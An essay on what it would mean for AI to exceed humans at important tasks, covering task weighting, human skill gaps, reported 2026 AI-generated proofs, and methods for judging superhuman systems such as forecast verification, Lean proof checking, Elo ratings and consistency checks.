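Of three groups, two prefer medicine to housing, two prefer housing to art, and two prefer art to medicine. Each task loses to another, so the majority has no favourite, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

Researchers can avoid it by asking people to divide 100 points between the tasks and averaging their answers. If three people gave care 70, 20 and 10 points, its weight would be 33%, and the system in the first example would beat the human. But people could exaggerate to influence the average, and the result would still depend on whom the researchers asked. People in care homes would probably choose different weights from software engineers. People may also know too little about some tasks, such as improving a method for predicting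 protein shapes, to judge what they are worth.

Someone choosing a system for a particular purpose does not need society to agree on which tasks are important. A hospital can give most weight to the tasks its staff need help with, and a games company can choose different ones. Both choices can be right, but outperforming humans on either set of tasks would not show that a system exceeds them at "anything important" in general.

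This approach also lets companies choose tests that suit their own products. OpenAI, which sells software that does office work, designed a test of office work, though it reported that a competitor's model came first. Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the results for each task separately, so readers can apply their own weights. They can also report how far the weights would have to change to reverse the result, such as the 43% for care in the first example.

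### Importance for safety

A task can also be important because doing it could cause harm. Few people would pay for help making a biological weapon, and it wouldn't be listed as a useful task in any survey, but developers need to know whether their systems can provide that help. OpenAI keeps a separate list of dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. It rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for cybersecurity, but found that the model's cybersecurity capabilities had not reached the top level, "Critical".

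Averages of any kind are a poor way to assess such dangers. A system that could break into a power station's computers would be dangerous even if it failed at everything else, so a safety assessor should look at the highest score among the dangerous capabilities. Fourati has the opposite worry, that an average will hide a serious weakness.

Safety can also make rare tasks important. Operators of a nuclear power station may spend only a few hours of their careers dealing with serious faults. A measure based on wages or working time would give those hours almost no weight, but a machine that did the routine work better than the operators and handled the faults worse would be a bad replacement for them.

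## What are humans unable to do?

People can echolocate, although Goldfeder and colleagues mention it as something animals do well and people do not. They want machines to fill the gaps "where humans are incapable". Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to judge how far away a wall is. In a 2021 study by Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues, 12 blind and 14 sighted volunteers practised echolocation in 20 sessions over ten weeks. They got better at judging the size of objects and at finding their way through virtual mazes, and some did about as well as people who had echolocated for years.

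Some people can learn to echolocate, but bats are still far better at it. Calling humans "incapable" of something can therefore mean anything from doing it worse than another animal to never being able to do it at all. The reason people fail also matters, because an instrument will fix some failures, while others require a computer, a lesson or more time.

### A missing sense

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people cannot detect electrical fields in water. Sharks use these fields to find fish buried in sand. Practice would not help a swimmer do the same, because people don't have the organs for it. A pair of electrodes and a sensitive meter would help, because they would turn the field into a number that the swimmer can read.

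Humans have the right organ for echolocation, but its range is too limited for them to locate a gnat without equipment, even after a lifetime of practice. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 vibrations per second. Sound at that pitch has a wavelength of 1.7 centimetres, and objects much smaller than the wavelength return only faint echoes. A bat calling at 100,000 vibrations per second can find small insects because its sound waves are about 3.4 millimetres long.

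### Too little speed or memory

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that people cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. John Machin calculated a hundred digits with pen and paper in 1706, so the obstacle for most people is storing the intermediate results. Zacharias Dase, a German calculating prodigy, may be an exception. He reportedly worked out 200 digits in his head in 1844, over about two months.

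Writing things down helps people less in chess. *Computers and chess masters* describes the machine that the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed, which would search the tree of possible moves exhaustively, whereas people concentrate on a few promising moves. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions per second, far more than anyone could write down in that time, let alone compare.

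Computers have worked out the best move in every chess endgame position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, White can force checkmate, but it takes more than 500 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of similar endings that a grandmaster would play them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. Each move is easy to follow, but nobody can see why it is better than the alternatives.

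### A pattern in plain view

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows blood vessels and where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Eye doctors look at these photographs every day but did not know that they could reveal the patient's sex.

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network would rate the man's as more likely to be male about 97% of the time. Its estimates of patients' ages were off by about three and a half years on average. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues confirmed the result for sex, with a figure of 93%, using software that let doctors build a network without writing code.

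The pattern was in front of the doctors, and they could look for as long as they wanted. They may have missed it because they had no reason to look for it, since doctors can just ask patients their sex. Or the human eye may be unable to detect it.

Parsa Delavari and colleagues tested this in 2023. They trained their own network, studied which parts of the photographs affected its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of these held up in a second set of photographs, and five of the nine in a third. In men, for instance, the blood vessels were longer in total and had more branches, and the area around the optic nerve was darker. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, they were no better than chance, or than people with no medical training, at telling men's eyes from women's, but afterwards they did much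 better.

So at least part of this gap came from people not knowing what to look for. The network may also use signals too faint or scattered for anyone to learn.

### The chimpanzee who beat the students

A 2007 memory experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake a lack of practice for a lack of ability. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested chimpanzees that had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and white squares soon covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Random touches would produce the right order less than 1% of the time.

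The best performer was a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. When the numerals stayed visible for 0.65 seconds, he and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 0.21 seconds, too short a time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40% and Ayumu stayed near 80%. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees have something like a photographic memory, which humans may have lost during evolution.

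But Ayumu had practised for a long time on an easier version of the task, and the students had hardly practised. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the 0.21-second version matched his accuracy. The following year, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students did substantially better than Ayumu.

Two people's success shows that humans can learn the task, though not that most people could. If nobody had repeated the experiment with people who had practiced, the task would still look like a good example of something chimpanzees can do and people can't. Any claim that people can't do a task needs the same check, using volunteers who have trained as long as their competitor.

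### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, and then teach them to grandmasters.

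AlphaZero turns each position into long lists of numbers. The researchers took positions in which it clearly preferred one line of play to others, and looked for a set of weights, v, that would separate them. If z⁺ is the list for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ the list for a position in a rejected one, the condition is:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here v · z is the sum of the numbers in the list, each multiplied by its weight. The condition had to hold at every step of the lines the researchers compared. Many sets of weights could satisfy it, so they picked the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at or near zero. They called each chosen set a concept and used it to find other positions in which AlphaZero's choice satisfied the same condition.

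Most of these concepts were not useful for teaching. The researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described a concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

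In one of the surviving puzzles, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which led Black to push a pawn to drive it away. AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed, which allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. This is normally a bad trade, and it would have lost without the pawn move.

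Four grandmasters who held or had held a world championship title took part. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
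| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is a measure of how far chance could have moved that average. Their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less certain but still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

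It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may have learned the particular concepts, or only that the answer would be a strange, quiet move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but think players at this level look for such moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle the question. The researchers used a similar comparison for the computer student, but not for the grandmasters. They also did not test whether the grandmasters' play improved in real games.

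The concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so the experiment provides little evidence about those that failed it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect that some would be hard to teach. Familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another strong chess network, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its best play.

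The experiment is still good evidence that people can quickly learn some of a superhuman machine's knowledge. The grandmasters matched a quarter of AlphaZero's moves at first, and nearly half after seeing only 12 to 16 worked examples each.

### Which humans, with which tools?

Whether people can do something often depends on whether "people" means one person alone, one person with equipment, or everyone over several centuries.

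| Task | One unaided person | One person with tools | Many people over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a weak electrical field in water | No | Yes, with electrodes and a meter | Yes, and they invented the meter |
| Calculate 100 digits of pi | Hardly anyone | Yes, with pen and paper | Yes, and trillions more with computers |
| Tell sex from a retinal photograph | Only after a lesson, and imperfectly | Yes, with a neural network | Yes, since 2018 |
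| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Nobody has | Yes, with an AI model | Not in 167 years without AI |

Goldfeder and colleagues do not say which of these they mean. If a skill gap is anything an unaided person cannot do, pocket calculators already fill many of them. If people may use any tool, including AI, there are no gaps left for AI to fill, because people can do anything an AI can do by using it. The most useful definition is between these two, where a skill gap would be a useful task that no group of people could complete in a reasonable time with the tools they had before AI. What counts as reasonable depends on the task, since a forecast of tomorrow's weather has to be ready before tomorrow, while a proof can be useful even if it takes a century.

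### The proofs of autumn 2026

In the ten weeks after 17 September 2026, AI systems solved problems that everyone who had tried them had failed to solve. In an article published on that date, Musser reported that Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do on his own. That may have been a fair description of his own work with it.

One of these problems is how few multiplications are needed to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for grids with n rows and n columns, or a trillion when n is 10,000. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced it to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier,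 2026) describes two AI-generated papers that OpenAI released on the problem. The first, released on 2 October, showed that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. The second, released on 24 November, presented a proof that no lower exponent is achievable. OpenAI reports that it has also written the exponent result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The second paper also gives a minimum for each grid size, which is 500 million multiplications or divisions when n is 10,000, but the Lean version does not cover that exact figure.

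Humans had not found the October result themselves, but they were capable of it. By the end of November, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and three other researchers had extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Within four weeks, Shpilka (2026) had written up the October result for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. People who can do this can evidently do mathematics of this kind. They had a large advantage over their predecessors, though, because they knew that 9/4 was achievable and roughly how.

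The November proof is harder to classify. It is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers, but people also had a reason unrelated to ability for not finding it. Anyone who believed the answer was 2 would have looked for faster methods and had little reason to try to prove that 9/4 was the limit.

The hardest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's model Claude. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone 68 years to read at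 ten pages a day.

A large group could read it much faster. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000. If they shared the pages equally, each would have about 31 and could finish in a few days. But none of them would then understand the whole proof in the sense that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard described to Fortune (2026), which is to "make it fit in your brain" so that you could work out the result again from the idea.

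The proof may contain a much shorter one. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein (2026) had written *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide to the part about the original Riemann Hypothesis, with the help of three AI systems. The guide still rests on 13 assumptions it does not prove. A shortened version of the computer proof followed on 25 November. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

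Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore the achievement of a person using a tool, although no earlier tool could have contributed so much.

People might also have found a proof without AI. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026) released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, which Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* described as entirely human. Another mathematician had been examining it for months and thought it looked good so far. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the 940-page draft within hours. If Masullo can repair it, then humans were able to prove the result but hadn't yet done so. His failure wouldn't show that nobody could have succeeded.

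Whether these proofs filled a gap also depends on what the task was. Braverman writes that some mathematicians think the aim was always human understanding, while others see the subject as something like a competitive sport. We now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but people who wanted to understand why still don't. Aaronson says in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), about OpenAI's October results, that he is sure mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas, if and when they understood them.

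Goldfeder and colleagues could count all of this as progress towards SAI, but mostly towards its first half, which is exceeding humans at tasks they can do. Machines have begun to do this with theorem proving. Finding a 500-move checkmate is a better example of a task humans can't do, though the task isn't very useful.

### Are some things closed to human understanding?

Several philosophers have argued that there are things people could never understand, however much time they had. In a 1989 paper, "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?", Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that thing. A monkey, for example, cannot grasp the idea of an electron. McGinn thought people are similarly unable to grasp whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

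McGinn rules out each way people might discover the missing property. They can learn about their experiences through introspection, but not about their brains. When they examine brains, they find cells and chemicals arranged in space, never an experience. McGinn held that they also can't infer the property from what they observe, the way physicists inferred the electron, because this kind of inference yields only concepts of the same general kind as the observations. Starting from physical facts about the brain would therefore lead only to more physical facts. He thought that the property is perfectly natural and that a different sort of mind might find it obvious.

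The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists have accepted concepts that resemble nothing anyone has observed, such as the curvature of space-time, because they explained the evidence. Scientists studying consciousness can also go beyond studying brains alone by comparing what happens in the brain with what people report feeling. McGinn could answer that this finds correlations but doesn't explain them. That is true so far, but it is to be expected of a young science. Daniel Dennett also objected that monkeys cannot even understand questions about electrons. Since people do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, the comparison with monkeys gives no reason to think that people cannot answer it.

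Noam Chomsky makes a more general argument from biology, dividing questions into problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. Rats can learn to run many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Human minds also evolved, and Chomsky compares their limits to those of the body. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he thinks that whatever allows people to form some scientific theories so easily must likewise prevent them from forming others.

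One reply is that people can extend what they were born with. No one is born able to think about a space with a million dimensions, but anyone who learns the notation can calculate distances in one. Chomsky's work on language shows how a finite set of rules can produce an unlimited number of sentences. This doesn't quite refute his argument, because an unlimited range can still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out 7. But his argument shows only that there are probably limits somewhere. It gives no way to tell a mystery from a problem nobody has solved yet, and in early 2026 someone could easily have misclassified the Riemann hypothesis.

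The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. His argument starts, like Hassabis's, from Turing completeness. If understanding is a kind of computation, a person can understand whatever an alien or a machine can, given enough time and something to write on. Deutsch also thinks that declaring part of nature permanently beyond human understanding is no better than appealing to the supernatural, since in both cases people stop looking for an explanation.

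The best objection to Deutsch's claim is that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it, which also weakens Hassabis's claim that brains can learn anything computable. Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 statements and definitions. A patient mathematician could probably follow any one of them, but following them all would confirm the result without revealing the idea behind it, just as someone can follow a 500-move checkmate and learn nothing about chess. Deutsch could reply that if there is an idea, people can find it and explain it to one another, and if there is none, there was nothing to understand. But then "anything that can be explained" comes close to meaning "anything that people can understand", which makes his claim nearly a tautology.

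He can avoid this by making a prediction. If Deutsch is right, and the machine's proof contains real ideas that make it work, mathematicians should eventually be able to state them in a form that one person can learn. They can try this with Alpöge's proof. If they produce a readable version within a few years, that would support Deutsch, at least in mathematics. Decades of failure would support Chomsky, particularly if AI systems kept using the same ideas to prove more theorems, with proofs that people could not follow either.

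## How can a machine be judged at something no human can do?

When a machine does something that no person can do, there is no human score for it to beat, and no expert can check the answer by doing the task. Depending on the task, judges can instead wait to see what happens, have a computer check each step, make machines compete, or look for contradictions in the machine's answers.

### Waiting for the answer

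Nobody can work out in their head where a hurricane will be in three days, but afterwards anyone can see where it went. The US National Hurricane Center scores a track forecast by the distance between the predicted position and the real one. It then compares this error with that of a simple baseline, which knows how past storms moved and how this one is moving, but nothing else about the current atmosphere:

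skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average forecast errors, in nautical miles, for Atlantic storms in 2025. The skill figures below follow from those numbers.

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead | Skill at 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI model | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 77% |
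| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 72% |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 65% |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 56% |
| Baseline | 88.8 | 293.5 | 428.8 | 0% |

The physics-based models solve equations for how air moves, while DeepMind's model learned from past weather. All five rows cover the same storms and times, so no model benefited from easier cases. The official forecast's small lead at five days rests on only 59 forecasts and could be due to chance. The official forecast also isn't purely human, because the centre's forecasters consult the models, and they began using AI ones in 2025.

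DeepMind's model was still the most accurate on storm tracks in early September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. The model's lead over two seasons is good evidence of its accuracy, though its forecast for this one storm proves little.

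That evidence covers only what the forecasters measured. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks better than its physics-based model did, but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

The scoring rule matters too. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will fall on one of five towns, and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who predicts all the rain for one town picked at random will usually be wrong twice, once where they predicted rain and once where it fell. Their squared errors, added up over the five towns, average 160, where lower is better. Another forecaster who predicts 2 millimetres everywhere always scores 80, but never warns anyone of heavy rain. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of weather models supported by the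 World Meteorological Organization, explains that many early AI models trained on squared error learned to smooth their forecasts in this way.

This may explain some of the disagreement about extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes a study that compared single best guesses and found AI models worse than a physics-based model at predicting record heat, cold and wind. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts that give probabilities for a range of outcomes. For heat, including record-breaking heat, the AI models beat the European centre's physics-based forecasts in every region and at every lead time tested.

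Judges also have to decide what the weather really was. Weather stations are far apart, so researchers often score forecasts against an "analysis", a map that combines observations with a model's estimates. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that this favours forecasts from the model that helped make the map, so they are collecting analyses from five centres. Direct measurements avoid the problem. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the European centre's AI model was about a day ahead of its physics-based one when scored against satellite measurements of sunlight, so a four-day forecast from the AI model was roughly as good as a three-day forecast from the other. But *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the physics-based model did better in some comparisons with wind measurements at weather stations.

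### Protein shapes

A machine's prediction of a protein's structure can be checked against laboratory experiments. In CASP, a contest held every two years, the organisers publish the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so teams cannot copy the answers. Teams submit their predictions, and *Protein Structure Tokenization* (2025) explains that assessors score them as the experimental results become available.

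To calculate CASP's best-known score, assessors line up the predicted structure with the real one and work out what percentage of the protein's building blocks are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% are within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 85. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92.

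The predictions are most useful for proteins that no laboratory has examined, but nobody can calculate this score for those proteins. Researchers therefore test methods for estimating how accurate a prediction is. *PSBench* (2025) reports on 38 such methods in the 2024 contest, which dealt with complexes of several protein chains. The highest correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.67. Biologists can use these estimates to decide which predictions to trust first, but they still need to test important predictions by experiment.

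### Checking a proof by computer

A mathematical proof can be checked without an experiment. A mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof as code in the programming language Lean. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes how Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and how a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of Lean's logic. The check works equally well whoever wrote the proof, even if nobody understands it. So mathematicians can rely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude, which Aaronson reports is written in Lean.

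The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. It can't confirm that this statement means what the mathematician intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a standard theorem, which implies, for example, that an unbroken mountain path with two ends has a highest point. It is easy to get the order of the words wrong when translating this into code:

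- "There is a point on the path that is at least as high as every point on it." This is the theorem.
- "For every point on the path, there is a point at least as high." This is trivial, because each point is as high as itself.

Lean would accept a one-line proof of the second version, and someone who didn't read the statement carefully might think the proof also proved the first. The type of number can cause a similar mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about translators who use the natural numbers, which start at 0, where the original problem allows negative numbers. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers.

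A reviewer also has to check that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a step they have not yet proved, so *AIProver* (2026) requires a finished proof to contain no "sorry". A computer can check this, but in the paper, a separate judge decides whether a Lean proof follows the same strategy as the original.

Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions that mathematicians have already examined. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests that reviewers use the time they save to judge whether a result is significant and whether its proof is insightful, which the kernel cannot do.

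### Ranking machines against one another

In a game like chess, judges can let the machines play. The Elo system turns their results into ratings. If a player's opponent is rated D points higher, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 700 points lower has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1.7%. That is less than two points over 100 games.

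After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the fixed number is 10, the weaker player would gain 9.8 points for winning and the stronger player less than 0.2.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would not change its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only in relation to the other players on the list. People get their official ratings by playing people, and chess programs get theirs mostly by playing other programs. The two lists may have different starting points, and programs often play under different time limits. If a champion has 2,850 points on the human list and a program has 3,550 on the computer list, we therefore can't just subtract one rating from the other and conclude that the champion would score 1.7% against the program.

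Matches between people and programs could connect the lists, but only roughly when the gap is this large. If the champion lost all 100 games, any sufficiently large gap would fit the result under the formula, and a larger gap would always fit slightly better.

A high rating also doesn't rule out serious weaknesses. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites research in which a Go program, of a kind that plays far better than people, lost to simple strategies designed to exploit it. A program's rating reflects its results against the opponents it has faced, and they may never have tried those strategies.

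### A perfect player

Judges can assess play in chess positions with seven or fewer pieces without relying on people or rival programs, because an endgame tablebase lists the result of every such position with perfect play. To build a tablebase, a computer starts with every checkmate and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When the computer can't label any more positions as won or lost, the rest are draws.

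A chess move is a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Researchers can count blunders the same way for a beginner, a grandmaster and a program. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counted human blunders in databases of millions of recorded games, and notes that even the world's best players make a significant number of errors in these simple-looking positions.

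Unlike an Elo rating, this standard has an upper limit, because no player can make fewer than zero blunders. But it doesn't measure everything that makes a good player. In a drawn position, a tablebase treats all moves that keep the draw as equal, although some are much more likely to lead the opponent into a mistake. And most chess positions have too many pieces for anyone to build a tablebase that covers them.

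### Looking for contradictions

Even when nobody can tell whether an answer is right, we can sometimes show that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a machine gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. A team can't win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so the machine should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it gives 40%, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

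Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board makes no difference to who should win. They rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, Leela's assessments changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it put Black's chances at 0%. A beginner could see that something was wrong without being able to find the best move.

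They also tested two language models now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 estimated the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. In 11% of cases, the sum was more than 20 points away from 100%. When the researchers told it to consider both questions together, this fell to 3%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became less consistent. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

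A forecaster whose probabilities are inconsistent can lose money whatever happens. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning and will bet at those odds, someone can sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses a more elaborate version of this guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is.

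The researchers compared the models' consistency with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The more consistent language models tended to be more accurate. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. But for the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlation was −0.36 on questions based on news articles, meaning that models that did better on this check tended to be less accurate on those questions.

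### Why consistency is not enough

A forecaster who says 50% to everything will pass several of these checks without knowing anything. More generally, two forecasters can both be consistent even though at least one is wrong, as when one gives a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain, and the other gives 20% and 80%.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that removing contradictions from forecasts does not by itself make them much more accurate. The researchers tried several ways to remove contradictions from forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Two methods removed every measured contradiction, but one improved the Brier score by only 2.8% and the other made it 4% worse. The researchers' own method trained another model to compare GPT-5.1's reasoning on related questions. It left some contradictions but improved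 the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from using the evidence better.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most language models already answered related questions consistently, but Yuan and colleagues still found many contradictions in GPT-5.1's forecasts. This may be partly because Yuan and colleagues asked each question separately, which makes contradictions more likely.

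Asking several machines has the same limitation as asking one machine several questions. Suppose two AI judges answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree on four. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so they have made at least four mistakes between them, and at least one judge scored 80% or less. If they agree on all ten, both could have scored 100%, or both could have scored zero. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses such disagreements to build alarms that can warn that at least one judge is unreliable, without anyone knowing the right answers. The judges may still be unreliable when no alarm goes off, especially if they learned from similar data and share the same mistakes.

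### Advice for the next fifty years

Suppose a machine recommends a pension reform and predicts that it will leave a country better off in 2075 than any alternative. No person can reliably do this, so it might seem a good task for a superhuman machine. But every standard is weak here:

- The outcome arrives only once, after fifty years, and nobody will see what would have happened under the other reforms.
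- A computer can check the arithmetic, but the conclusion also depends on assumptions about birth rates, technology and future governments.
- Judges could compare the advice of several machines, but they would be choosing the most convincing answer, which may not be the best one.
- Consistency checks could expose a bad plan, but many incompatible plans would pass.

People also disagree about what "better off" means, and no forecast can settle that.

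A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a trusted machine forecasts a 90% chance that a bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it forecasts a 5% chance, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast could look accurate afterwards. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't address this problem.

There is therefore little evidence that a machine gives better long-range policy advice than people, however well it does at chess or mathematics. There is also little evidence that human advisers are better. This limits what anyone could show about Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, since a system might learn a useful task beyond human ability without anyone being able to confirm it.

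Developers can still make and test narrower claims. They can report how accurate a machine's one-year forecasts of employment or tax revenue have been, although that is only weak evidence about its fifty-year forecasts. Governments can also try a policy in randomly chosen towns before adopting it nationally. Comparing those towns with the rest after five years would test the machine's predictions for that period, but not for 2075.

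## What would a system have to do to exceed humans at anything important?

Even if everyone agreed on a list of important tasks and on how well people do each one, "exceed humans at anything important" could still mean four different things:

- Everything now: one system already beats people at every important task.
- One learner: one system can learn to beat people at each important task, and keeps its old skills as it learns new ones.
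- A system for each: for every important task, someone can make a system that beats people at it, even if that system can do nothing else.
- Most tasks: one system already beats people at more than half of the important tasks.

It is easy to confuse one learner that exceeds humans at every important task with a separate system for each task. Every child in a school has a mother, but they don't all have the same one. Similarly, for each important task there could be a system that exceeds humans at it, without any single learner exceeding humans at all of them.

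Suppose only four tasks are important, and three imaginary systems can do the following:

| | Prove theorems | Draft contracts | Forecast storms | Help patients out of bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office system | Better than people now | Better than people now | Better than people now | Cannot learn |
| Apprentice | Can learn and remember | Can learn and remember | Can learn and remember | Can learn and remember |
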